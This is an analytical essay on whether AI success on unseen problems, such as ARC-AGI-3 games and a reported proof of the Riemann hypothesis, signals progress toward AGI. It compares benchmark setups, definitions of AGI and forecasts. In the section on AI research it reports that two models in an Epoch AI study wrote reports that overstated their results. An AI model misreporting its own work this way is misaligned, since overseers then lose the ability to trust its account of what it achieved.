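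The two setups differ in what they keep from earlier moves. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. The other, called a provider adapter, uses the company's own software to preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next and to condense it when it gets too long.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
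| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The setup even changes which company leads. But because the scoring is squared, a model with a lower score may not have failed many games. If GPT-6.2 Astra had finished every level with 19% more actions than the human baseline, it would have scored about 70%.

The number of actions also doesn't show how much a run costs. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. A person who took the full 20 minutes on a game would have to charge more than $1,000 an hour to cost as much.

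### Practising for a test of unpractised skill

Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should be able to practise for a good test, and he tried to choose puzzles that would be hard to generate automatically. But a developer can now have a model invent millions of puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the working that led to correct answers. After that training, the private puzzles are only new examples of a familiar kind.

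The foundation believes that this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether companies intended it or not. One piece of evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code while working on a puzzle that the foundation had presented as a grid of digits. The prompt didn't name the test or assign colours to the digits, but Gemini wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its working. This shows that Gemini was trained on some ARC material, but not how much.

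With practice, even a small model can do well on version 1 of ARC. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes how the company's researchers trained a model with 75 million parameters on ARC data alone. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on a single chip. The model solved about 76% of the public test puzzles in version 1, but nobody would call it generally intelligent, since it can do nothing else. It solved only about 17% of version 2, so the later puzzles were harder to master through practice.

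In Chollet's formula, practice counts as experience and lowers the result. The published scores don't account for practice, because the companies do not disclose how many such puzzles their models trained on. Two models with the same score could therefore differ as much as systems A and B.

Version 3 has raised the same suspicion. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public and may have trained it on similar games. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, where it only matched Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was also much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unusual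 way. Ning thinks these results fit training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

Chollet and the foundation have responded partly by changing the test. Version 3 has only 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones and deliberately different from them, so learning the public games does not teach a model the private ones. The official ranking also excludes software that people build specially for the test. In an early trial, such software from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Chollet argues that ordinary people need no such guidance, so a generally intelligent system shouldn't either, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

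This rule proved hard to apply to memory. OpenAI complained that the standard setup discarded its model's reasoning after every move, and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% when the reasoning was kept and 7.8% when it wasn't. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers, provided it reports the settings and the cost, but he rules out anything that contains knowledge of the test. This is reasonable, because a person playing these games also remembers the previous move.

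Keeping the games secret does less to answer the objection about practice, because training on thousands of similar games would also help with the private ones if the model can apply what it learned. Some of that improvement would be the generalization Chollet wants to measure, and some would be familiarity with the genre. Another problem would remain even if nobody practised. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence. The foundation itself does not treat a perfect score as proof of AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation explains that the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, unlike in the real world.

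### Physics without Einstein

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would be much harder to practise for. The News' *New AGI benchmark* quotes his suggestion to train a model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity. In 1915, Albert Einstein completed this theory, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. If the model succeeded, Hassabis would call it AGI.

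This test wouldn't work on a current model, because its training data includes many explanations of the theory. Removing everything written after 1911 would make the problem unseen for a model trained on the rest. As with First Proof's unpublished lemmas, the examiners would know that a solution exists and could recognise it.

They would have to be careful with hints. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, so the training text would contain his starting point. A prompt that asked for a theory of curved space and time would give away much of the rest.

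Elon Musk objected that the test asks for more than human-level ability. He has a point, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. A model that passed would be extraordinary, but failing would not show that a model was less capable than most people. Hassabis can reply that he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans can show, which include Einstein's.

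Some models have already been trained only on old text, though they are far from being able to do physics. Hayk Grigorian, a student, trained a small one on nineteenth-century texts from London. Ars Technica reported in 2025 that when he prompted it with the year 1834, it wrote about protests in the city and Lord Palmerston, and he then found that there had been such protests. The model had pieced this together from its training text, which is impressive for its size but is recall rather than discovery. Ranke-4B, from researchers in Zurich and Cologne, includes a version trained on text up to 1913. It is meant to show historians how people of the time wrote and thought.

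The limited amount of text is a serious obstacle. Ranke-4B was trained on about 80 billion tokens, fewer than the 130 billion that OpenAI's agents wrote while solving Navier–Stokes. A model of this kind might fail to find general relativity simply because it was trained on too little text to reason well about anything. Misdated pages and old books with modern introductions could also add later knowledge to the training data.

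### Can a language model invent a premise?

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks a language model would fail Hassabis's test for a deeper reason. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, uses a distinction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, which Peirce himself illustrated with a bag of beans:

| Inference | Given | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are from this bag. | These beans are white. |
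| Induction | These beans are from this bag. These beans are white. | All the beans in this bag are white. |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans are from this bag. |

Of deduction, induction and abduction, only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Abduction means guessing at an explanation, which for Zahavy includes inventing a new rule to explain a surprising fact. He accepts that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but argues that they are structurally incapable of the abductive "jump".

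Zahavy's case study is general relativity. Induction needs data, and there was hardly any that contradicted Newton. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Measurements accurate to one part in a billion had also shown that the mass which resists acceleration equals the mass which gravity pulls on, but Newton's theory could accommodate that as a coincidence. Deduction could not supply the new premises either, because it has to start from premises. Zahavy argues that Einstein found them by imagining physical situations, such as what a person would feel in free fall. He concludes that a machine would need a world model, meaning a consistent simulation of physical reality, to do the same. But he thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory if it were given Einstein's premises.

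The word "abduction" is too broad for this argument. Language models routinely read an error message and guess which line of a program caused it, which is reasoning from a rule and a result to a case, much as in the example with the beans. Zahavy's claim is plausible only for the harder kind of abduction, in which no existing rule explains the result.

The mathematical results since January don't test that kind directly. A proof starts from accepted axioms, so the solver doesn't have to invent them, however original the proof is. This applies even to the Yang–Mills proof, which concerns a theory physicists had already written down.

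ARC-AGI-3 comes closer, because a player has to guess the laws of a small world from a few observations. GPT-6 Astra did this more efficiently than most people, using only grids of coloured squares, without a body or laboratory. That would have been impossible if language models were "structurally incapable" of finding any new rule. But the games use a few simple mechanics, and a player can check a guess with the next keypress, whereas Einstein had to wait until 1919 for astronomers to measure how the Sun bends starlight. The ARC Prize Foundation evidently sees a gap here too. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

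### From mathematics to research and software

In its ARC-AGI-3 paper, the foundation suggests that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough background knowledge and a program can check whether an answer is right. Mathematics fits this description almost perfectly. AI research fits it less well. Models have been trained on the literature and can run experiments that show that a method failed, but no program can decide whether a study answers its question.

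In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test of this kind in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Models that had not seen a recent human method for training language models had to invent one that was equally good. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still did not fully solve the task, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

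In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering on their own, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the agents were evidently better at building and running the experiments than at reaching conclusions that specialists would accept.

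These results are weak evidence that success in mathematics doesn't carry over to other research, because neither model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5, had resolved any of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. Their failure to invent a training method may have had little to do with the subject. A better comparison would give the same research task to GPT-6 Astra or OpenAI's October model, with no knowledge of the human solution.

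For software, scores for the same models are available. ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* gives results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software development and similar work, which appear here beside the results on Erdős's conjectures:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Erdős conjectures resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 2 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 0 of 68 |
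| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 0 of 68 |

GPT-6 Astra kept its lead on the conjectures when Epoch repeated the attempts, but on Terminal-Bench, which tests software tasks, it led Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points. If Terminal-Bench had 100 tasks, each score would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the two models are practically tied.

By contrast, GPT-6 Astra did better than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in both software and mathematics. Its software score was more than 20 points higher. Better general reasoning would explain both gains, but so would separate training for each. Anthropic may also have put more of its effort into software, which would explain how Fable 5.1 kept up there without resolving any conjectures.

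## Whether solving unseen problems should count as a milestone toward AGI

People who call a mathematical result a milestone toward AGI can mean three different things:

- Solving such problems is necessary for AGI, so a system that cannot do it does not qualify.
- It is sufficient, so any system that can do it qualifies.
- It is good evidence of progress, so a success should make people think AGI is closer.

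Showing that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not amount to AGI doesn't settle how much the proof should change anyone's mind about AGI. A cough is neither necessary nor sufficient for pneumonia, but a doctor who hears one still takes the possibility more seriously. Whether solving an unseen problem amounts to AGI, and how strongly it suggests AGI, also depend on the problem, which can be anything from a jammed lock to the Riemann hypothesis, unsettled since 1859.

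### What the definitions require

Understanding AI raises the possibility of models that solve the toughest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Suppose such a system proved the Riemann hypothesis but failed at most other ordinary tasks. Today's models are far more versatile, but the extreme case shows which abilities each definition of AGI emphasizes.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. The agent's score is the sum, over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, of

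2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

where V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which is at most 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so a game that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30.

An environment that rewards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to include a proof checker, which probably takes thousands of bits, so its weight is minute and succeeding there would barely raise the total. Legg and Hutter make the same point about IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which they rank below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. But failing to plan a wedding would barely lower the imaginary system's score, because a world with weddings also takes a very long program to describe. The system would score low because it failed at very simple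 games. Legg and Hutter allow that people may not do especially well on this measure either. Nobody can compute the measure, so, like Chollet's, it is a definition rather than a test.

Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, also worked on the best-known practical scheme. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems separately for performance and generality. A "Competent AGI" must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. It may be superhuman at some of them, but excelling at one does not make up for failing at most others. The imaginary system would therefore be a superhuman narrow AI. The ratings depend on what a system can do, not how it does it, so it would not matter whether the proof contained a new idea.

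Morris and colleagues did not specify the list of tasks, and they doubted that anyone could easily find a set both necessary and sufficient. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) addresses this by listing the cognitive abilities an AGI should match. It finds that existing tests cover too few of these abilities and lack solid comparisons with people.

A definition that does give numbers comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. For them, an AGI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each, following a theory that psychologists developed from a century of human test results. GPT-5 scored as follows in 2025:

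| Ability | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| General knowledge | 9 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 |
| Hearing | 6 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Retrieval from long-term memory | 4 |
| Vision | 4 |
| Speed | 3 |
| Storage in long-term memory | 0 |
| **Total** | **57%** |

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematical ability, which is scored only up to calculus, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its mathematics score. Unseen problems count toward on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 could have gained at most three points. A system with full marks in both abilities and zero in the rest would score 20%.

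Adding up a model's scores may even be too generous. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means being adequate at everything, so one severe weakness should count heavily. GPT-5 scored 0 on long-term memory, so multiplying its ten scores together and taking the tenth root also gives 0.

Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* describes what Legg now calls "minimal AGI" as the point at which an AI stops failing at cognitive tasks in ways that would surprise us in a person. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he reserves "full AGI" for systems that cover the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The imaginary system would have one of the exceptional abilities of a full AGI without being even a minimal AGI. That combination is very rare in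 people, who nearly always learn to hold a conversation before they prove theorems.

A famous proof is not sufficient for AGI under any of these definitions. It is also not necessary for minimal or competent AGI, although full AGI may require something comparable. The remaining question is how strongly such a proof counts as evidence of progress toward AGI.

### The case for counting it

The OpenAI researchers Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu make the most developed case, in a podcast summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. A proof requires long, consistent reasoning, and a single mistake can invalidate it. A system that can produce long proofs must therefore be able to find and fix its own errors. Bubeck thinks this ability will carry over to biology and materials science, much as students learn mathematics to think logically rather than to write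 proofs for a living.

Errors compound over a long proof. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, a proof of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of being correct, but a proof of 10,000 steps has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance. If the model also catches and repairs 99% of its mistakes, the longer proof is correct about 90% of the time. Small improvements in the accuracy of each step cannot easily replace this self-correction. Bubeck measures progress by what he calls "AGI time", the length of human thinking that a model can imitate. He says it has grown from minutes to days, or even a week, in two years.

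Ryu's own result with ChatGPT supports the argument less well because he was the one who caught the errors, even though the question was 42 years old and he had already spent more than 40 hours on it without AI. GPT-6 Astra's proofs in First Proof's October round are better evidence, since no person corrected its work along the way. When a model works with Lean, the software finds many of the errors, so a Lean proof is weaker evidence that the model could have found them itself.

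A proof of an open problem also cannot have come from memory, which is the most common innocent explanation for a high test score. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, adds that the Riemann hypothesis was not a convenient choice. People had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem, whereas earlier results left reasonable doubt about whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. This is a good answer to the charge that the milestone was chosen after the fact, although companies had tried the problem several times before solving it.

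Whether such a proof is evidence of ability at other work may depend on the kind of proof. In Dwarkesh Patel's July 2026 interview *Grant Sanderson*, Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, considered two possibilities. The proof might connect two existing fields, as one would expect from a model that knows every field well, but he thought this would have little to do with being good at office work. Or it might require building a new body of theory, which would be a larger departure from the way models are intelligent now. If Levent Alpöge is right that the new part of the November proof is a link between older ideas, the proof is closer to the first kind, which Sanderson expected to carry over least to other work.

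People naturally infer general ability from a hard proof because the inference works for humans. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists put a general factor at the top of their theories of intelligence. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI systems. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described models as having "jagged intelligence" because they could win an olympiad gold medal and still make mistakes in elementary mathematics (Observer, 2026). The gaps have narrowed since then. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, also mastered the games of ARC-AGI-3, though that could be the result of separate training rather than general ability.

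Legg treated the autumn's results as evidence of progress toward AGI. Since 2009 he had put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with that figure and thought it premature to declare AGI achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By late November he had raised his estimate to 65%, Inc. Russia reports. The Riemann proof can account for only part of this moderate increase, because new work in physics appeared in the same weeks.

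### Mathematics is easy to check

The number theorist Andrew Granville told Bulgarian television that mathematics is easy for AI because people can state the goal clearly to a computer (BNT's *Изкуственият интелект овладя математиката*). When somebody asks for a beautiful poem, the goal is unclear. Reinforcement learning therefore works better for mathematics than for poems or weddings, and on this view the results show how well AI can do in a field that suits its training method.

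Bubeck replies that OpenAI's training methods are general, not specific to mathematics. But a general method still needs some way to score attempts. Yudkowsky is more careful and expects the methods to make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, which he thinks includes making better AI. That would change the world enormously, but he still accepts the objection's premise that the methods depend on testable results.

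Many important questions cannot be tested quickly. Patel's interview *Terence Tao* discusses the example of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the solar system but gave the planets circular orbits. His model made worse predictions than Ptolemy's, which had the Earth at the centre, so a program that scored the two theories on accuracy would have rejected the better idea. Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* describes a different difficulty in economics. If a central bank warns that inflation will persist, lenders and investors react to the warning, so the forecast alters what it was meant to predict, which does not happen with predictions about prime numbers.

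The objection applies less to the hardest problems than to exercises. Lean can check a finished proof, and individual lemmas before then, but it can't determine which approach will succeed. When Claude's ideas for the Riemann hypothesis failed in August, no program could have measured how far each one was from a proof. To find a proof this way, a system has to judge for itself which ideas are promising. Most research requires the same judgment, which is one of the better reasons to expect some of the ability to carry over.

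### Driving, robots and cats

After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed people to the "Singularity". Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied on November 22 that there are still no level-5 autonomous cars, which could drive anywhere without a person (NDTV, 2026). He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while companies have billions of hours of training data. He also wrote that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

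Some readers replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, but at 16 waking hours a day that is only about 100,000 hours. Even one billion hours of driving data is 10,000 times as much. LeCun's point is about how efficiently a system learns, which is also what Chollet wants to measure. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not show how efficiently the system that produced it had learned.

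Another reader objected that driverless taxis already carry passengers and drive better than people. These taxis are level 4, meaning they work only in certain areas and conditions. At the end of 2024 they made only about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. They have spread since then, but level 5 would still be a considerable step.

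Definitions of AGI differ on whether physical abilities count. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its body. Morris and colleagues do not require physical tasks, but they allow that some cognitive tasks may need experience of the physical world. Hassabis includes physical intelligence. In remarks from January 2026, which Marcus (2026) transcribes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he mentioned elite athletes and said that robotics was still a long way off.

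LeCun's examples are good evidence against Musk's claim that superintelligence has arrived. They are weaker evidence that the proof is uninformative, because an ability can be remarkable even if robots lack it.

### Posing questions and understanding answers

Hassabis also thinks solving problems is the easier part of science. In the same January interview, he said that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than proving one, and that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI no matter how many Erdős problems they solved. In February he said that asking the right questions separates great scientists from good ones.

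Terence Tao makes a related argument about mathematics. In *Math 2.0*, a lecture at Caltech on October 9, 2026, he said that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that further "blind optimization" of it now harms the subject's long-term health. The Indian Express reports that he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the surroundings but are not the destination. Mathematicians can learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the final solution, so reaching it too quickly may cut the exploration short. He repeated the argument at Harvard, where he urged mathematicians to focus on posing new questions, explaining what theorems mean and coordinating the tools, according to Soha's *'Thần đồng toán học' Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học*.

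In the spring, Tao had already proposed judging success differently, by whether somebody can give a talk about a proof and take questions, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). By that standard, the Riemann proof is not finished. James Maynard of Oxford believes nobody fully understands it yet, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng, who compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but not in mountaineering.

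The proof can be a small part of the work behind a theorem. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the former research mathematician David Bessis (2026) calls one theorem in an old preprint his second-best result, although it was easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that let him state it simply. Other mathematicians later took up those definitions in a 700-page book. A count of solved problems would have missed most of what he contributed.

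Some of these arguments do not bear on AGI. Tao is mainly concerned with what is good for mathematics, and a proof that is bad for young researchers can still take great ability to find. Cheng also concedes the achievement, because the helicopter in the comparison does reach the top, which is enough if the question is whether a machine can get there.

Hassabis's claim that posing a problem is harder than solving it is relevant to AGI, but it is doubtful that this is always true. Riemann proposed his hypothesis in a single paper, and mathematicians have failed to prove it in the 167 years since. Few people have posed such a fruitful question, so posing one may be rarer than solving one without taking more effort. A good question is also harder to recognise than a good proof, since its value may become clear only after decades. That makes it difficult to train a model to ask good questions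 or to show that a model cannot.

In 2021, before language models did any research, AI helped Marc Lackenby of Oxford and his colleagues, working with DeepMind, find a conjecture linking two areas of topology. Their first conjecture was wrong because it left out a quantity. Lackenby said in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that the AI had already detected that quantity, but the team had dismissed it as noise. The mathematicians still decided which questions deserved attention, which is the part that Hassabis and Tao care about.

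### A test that most people would fail

Hardly anyone could prove an open conjecture, however long they tried, so proving one cannot be necessary for human-level intelligence in the ordinary sense. The same is true of passing Hassabis's 1911 test.

A minimal AGI would need to solve ordinary unseen problems, but it would not need to solve famous ones, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis. People constantly deal with small problems whose solutions they have never learned, such as getting into the house when the key has snapped in the lock. Hendrycks and colleagues include this ability in on-the-spot reasoning, and Morris and colleagues require a general system to learn new skills. A system that could handle only familiar situations would fail both definitions, and it would keep failing in ways that surprise us.

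The objection is weaker against Hassabis's own, broader definition of AGI, but no single person meets that standard. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid it because they want to compare an AI with one well-educated person, not with everyone's combined skills.

### Moving the criterion

Defenders of AI often complain that critics change the test whenever a machine passes it. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost". In mathematics, for example, Kevin Buzzard told Live Science in 2025 that the field had not had its Deep Blue moment, when a computer produces a proof that no human can find, and that no system had ever told mathematicians something interesting they did not already know. Within about a year AI had easily passed the second test, and the Riemann proof comes close to passing the first, although a human guided it.

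Dropping a test can be reasonable, though. Legg and Hutter observed in 2007 that people had once thought of memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of intelligence, until simple machines did both. The tests did not measure what people had assumed. The same was true of Olympiad problems. Around 2023, Patel asked Sanderson whether an AI that could win a gold medal would be AGI, and Sanderson answered that it would turn out to be one more benchmark. He was right, and because he said so in advance, he was not changing the standard after the fact. One reason he gives is that contestants can train for many of the problems. By 2024, a specialised program had solved that year's geometry question in 19 seconds.

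The criterion for AGI can also become easier to meet. On social media, Legg has described AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus objects in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that this is much less demanding than the definition he and Legg publicly discussed a year earlier.

A definition that fixes its standard beforehand prevents both kinds of change. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues highly on this because it specifies which people to compare systems with and uses established tests. The approach still doesn't settle whether a system may rely on a person's prompts to show its abilities. This matters a great deal for the Riemann proof, since Alpöge's guidance was more than a prompt.

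### Forecasts and events

People were excited partly because few forecasters had expected a proof in 2026, as this selection shows. The expert panel's figures come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute. The 10% figure comes from Understanding AI, and the forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis come from thezvi.

| When | Who | Forecast |
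|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Matt Schwartz and Daniel Litt | A bet at even odds on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 |
| Early 2025 | Demis Hassabis | DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem |
| Late 2025 | Median of an expert panel | 20% that AI solves a Millennium problem, or substantially helps, by 2030, and 60% by 2040 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, a forecasting site | The Riemann hypothesis falls in the 2040s |
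| 2026 | Superforecasters, people with an excellent record | 10% for a further Millennium problem by the end of the year |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | The Riemann hypothesis falls perhaps in 2050 |
| November 2026 | Metaculus, a week before the proof | The Riemann hypothesis falls in 2035 |

Schwartz won $200 with 41 days to spare. Hassabis's prediction was off by only a few months, although OpenAI got there first. Tao made his guess 35 days before Alpöge's announcement and thought the problem needed something beyond current AI. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* says his date was for humans and AI working together, so the human contribution to the proof does not make his guess correct. Claude did no better when asked for the chance of a proof within about 40 days. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

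Some of these forecasts are less wrong than they look. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only after the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, which involves a two-year wait. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the panel, gave 2% for 2027 mainly because of this rule, and he will almost certainly be right. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035 in mid-2026, from only 17 forecasters. It requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's proof has so far met neither condition.

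Forecasters were also less surprised by who solved a problem than by when. In November 2025, forecasters answering isinlor's (2020) question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* gave a 38% chance that it would. AI did solve the next one, Navier–Stokes, which was not a great surprise given that forecast.

### What a surprise shows

A single wrong forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster's judgment, since someone who gives a 10% chance to each of ten unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. Many errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, and forecasts for FrontierMath were also too low. But these errors are not independent, because the forecasts shared an assumption about how fast AI would improve at mathematics. If that assumption was wrong, it caused most of the errors.

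Correct predictions can also mislead, because among thousands of guesses some will be right by luck. In July an X user wrote a fictional timeline that dated the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to November 21, 2026, the day the Lean community certified the proof. The same timeline dated the proof of Gödel's theorem to the following February, although mathematicians proved it in 1931.

A surprise measures how far an event is from what people expected. AI may have more general ability than forecasters thought, or the Riemann hypothesis may have needed less of it, and either would have surprised them equally. Mayland had worried about the second possibility because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and the reverse. He knew that his sense of how hard the Millennium problems are might not apply to a computer, but he still gave an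 AI solution by 2030 only a 40% chance.

Forecasts for unrelated tasks can help distinguish the two explanations. If AI reaches milestones earlier than forecast in every field, a general ability is the simpler explanation, but if it does so only where a program can check the answers, forecasters have mostly misjudged mathematics. The same panel also predicted what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars will make in 2027. The experts' median was 7.3%, while Mayland, who expected regulation and manufacturing to slow the rollout, said 2.2%. Those obstacles have little to do with intelligence, so even this comparison will be rough.
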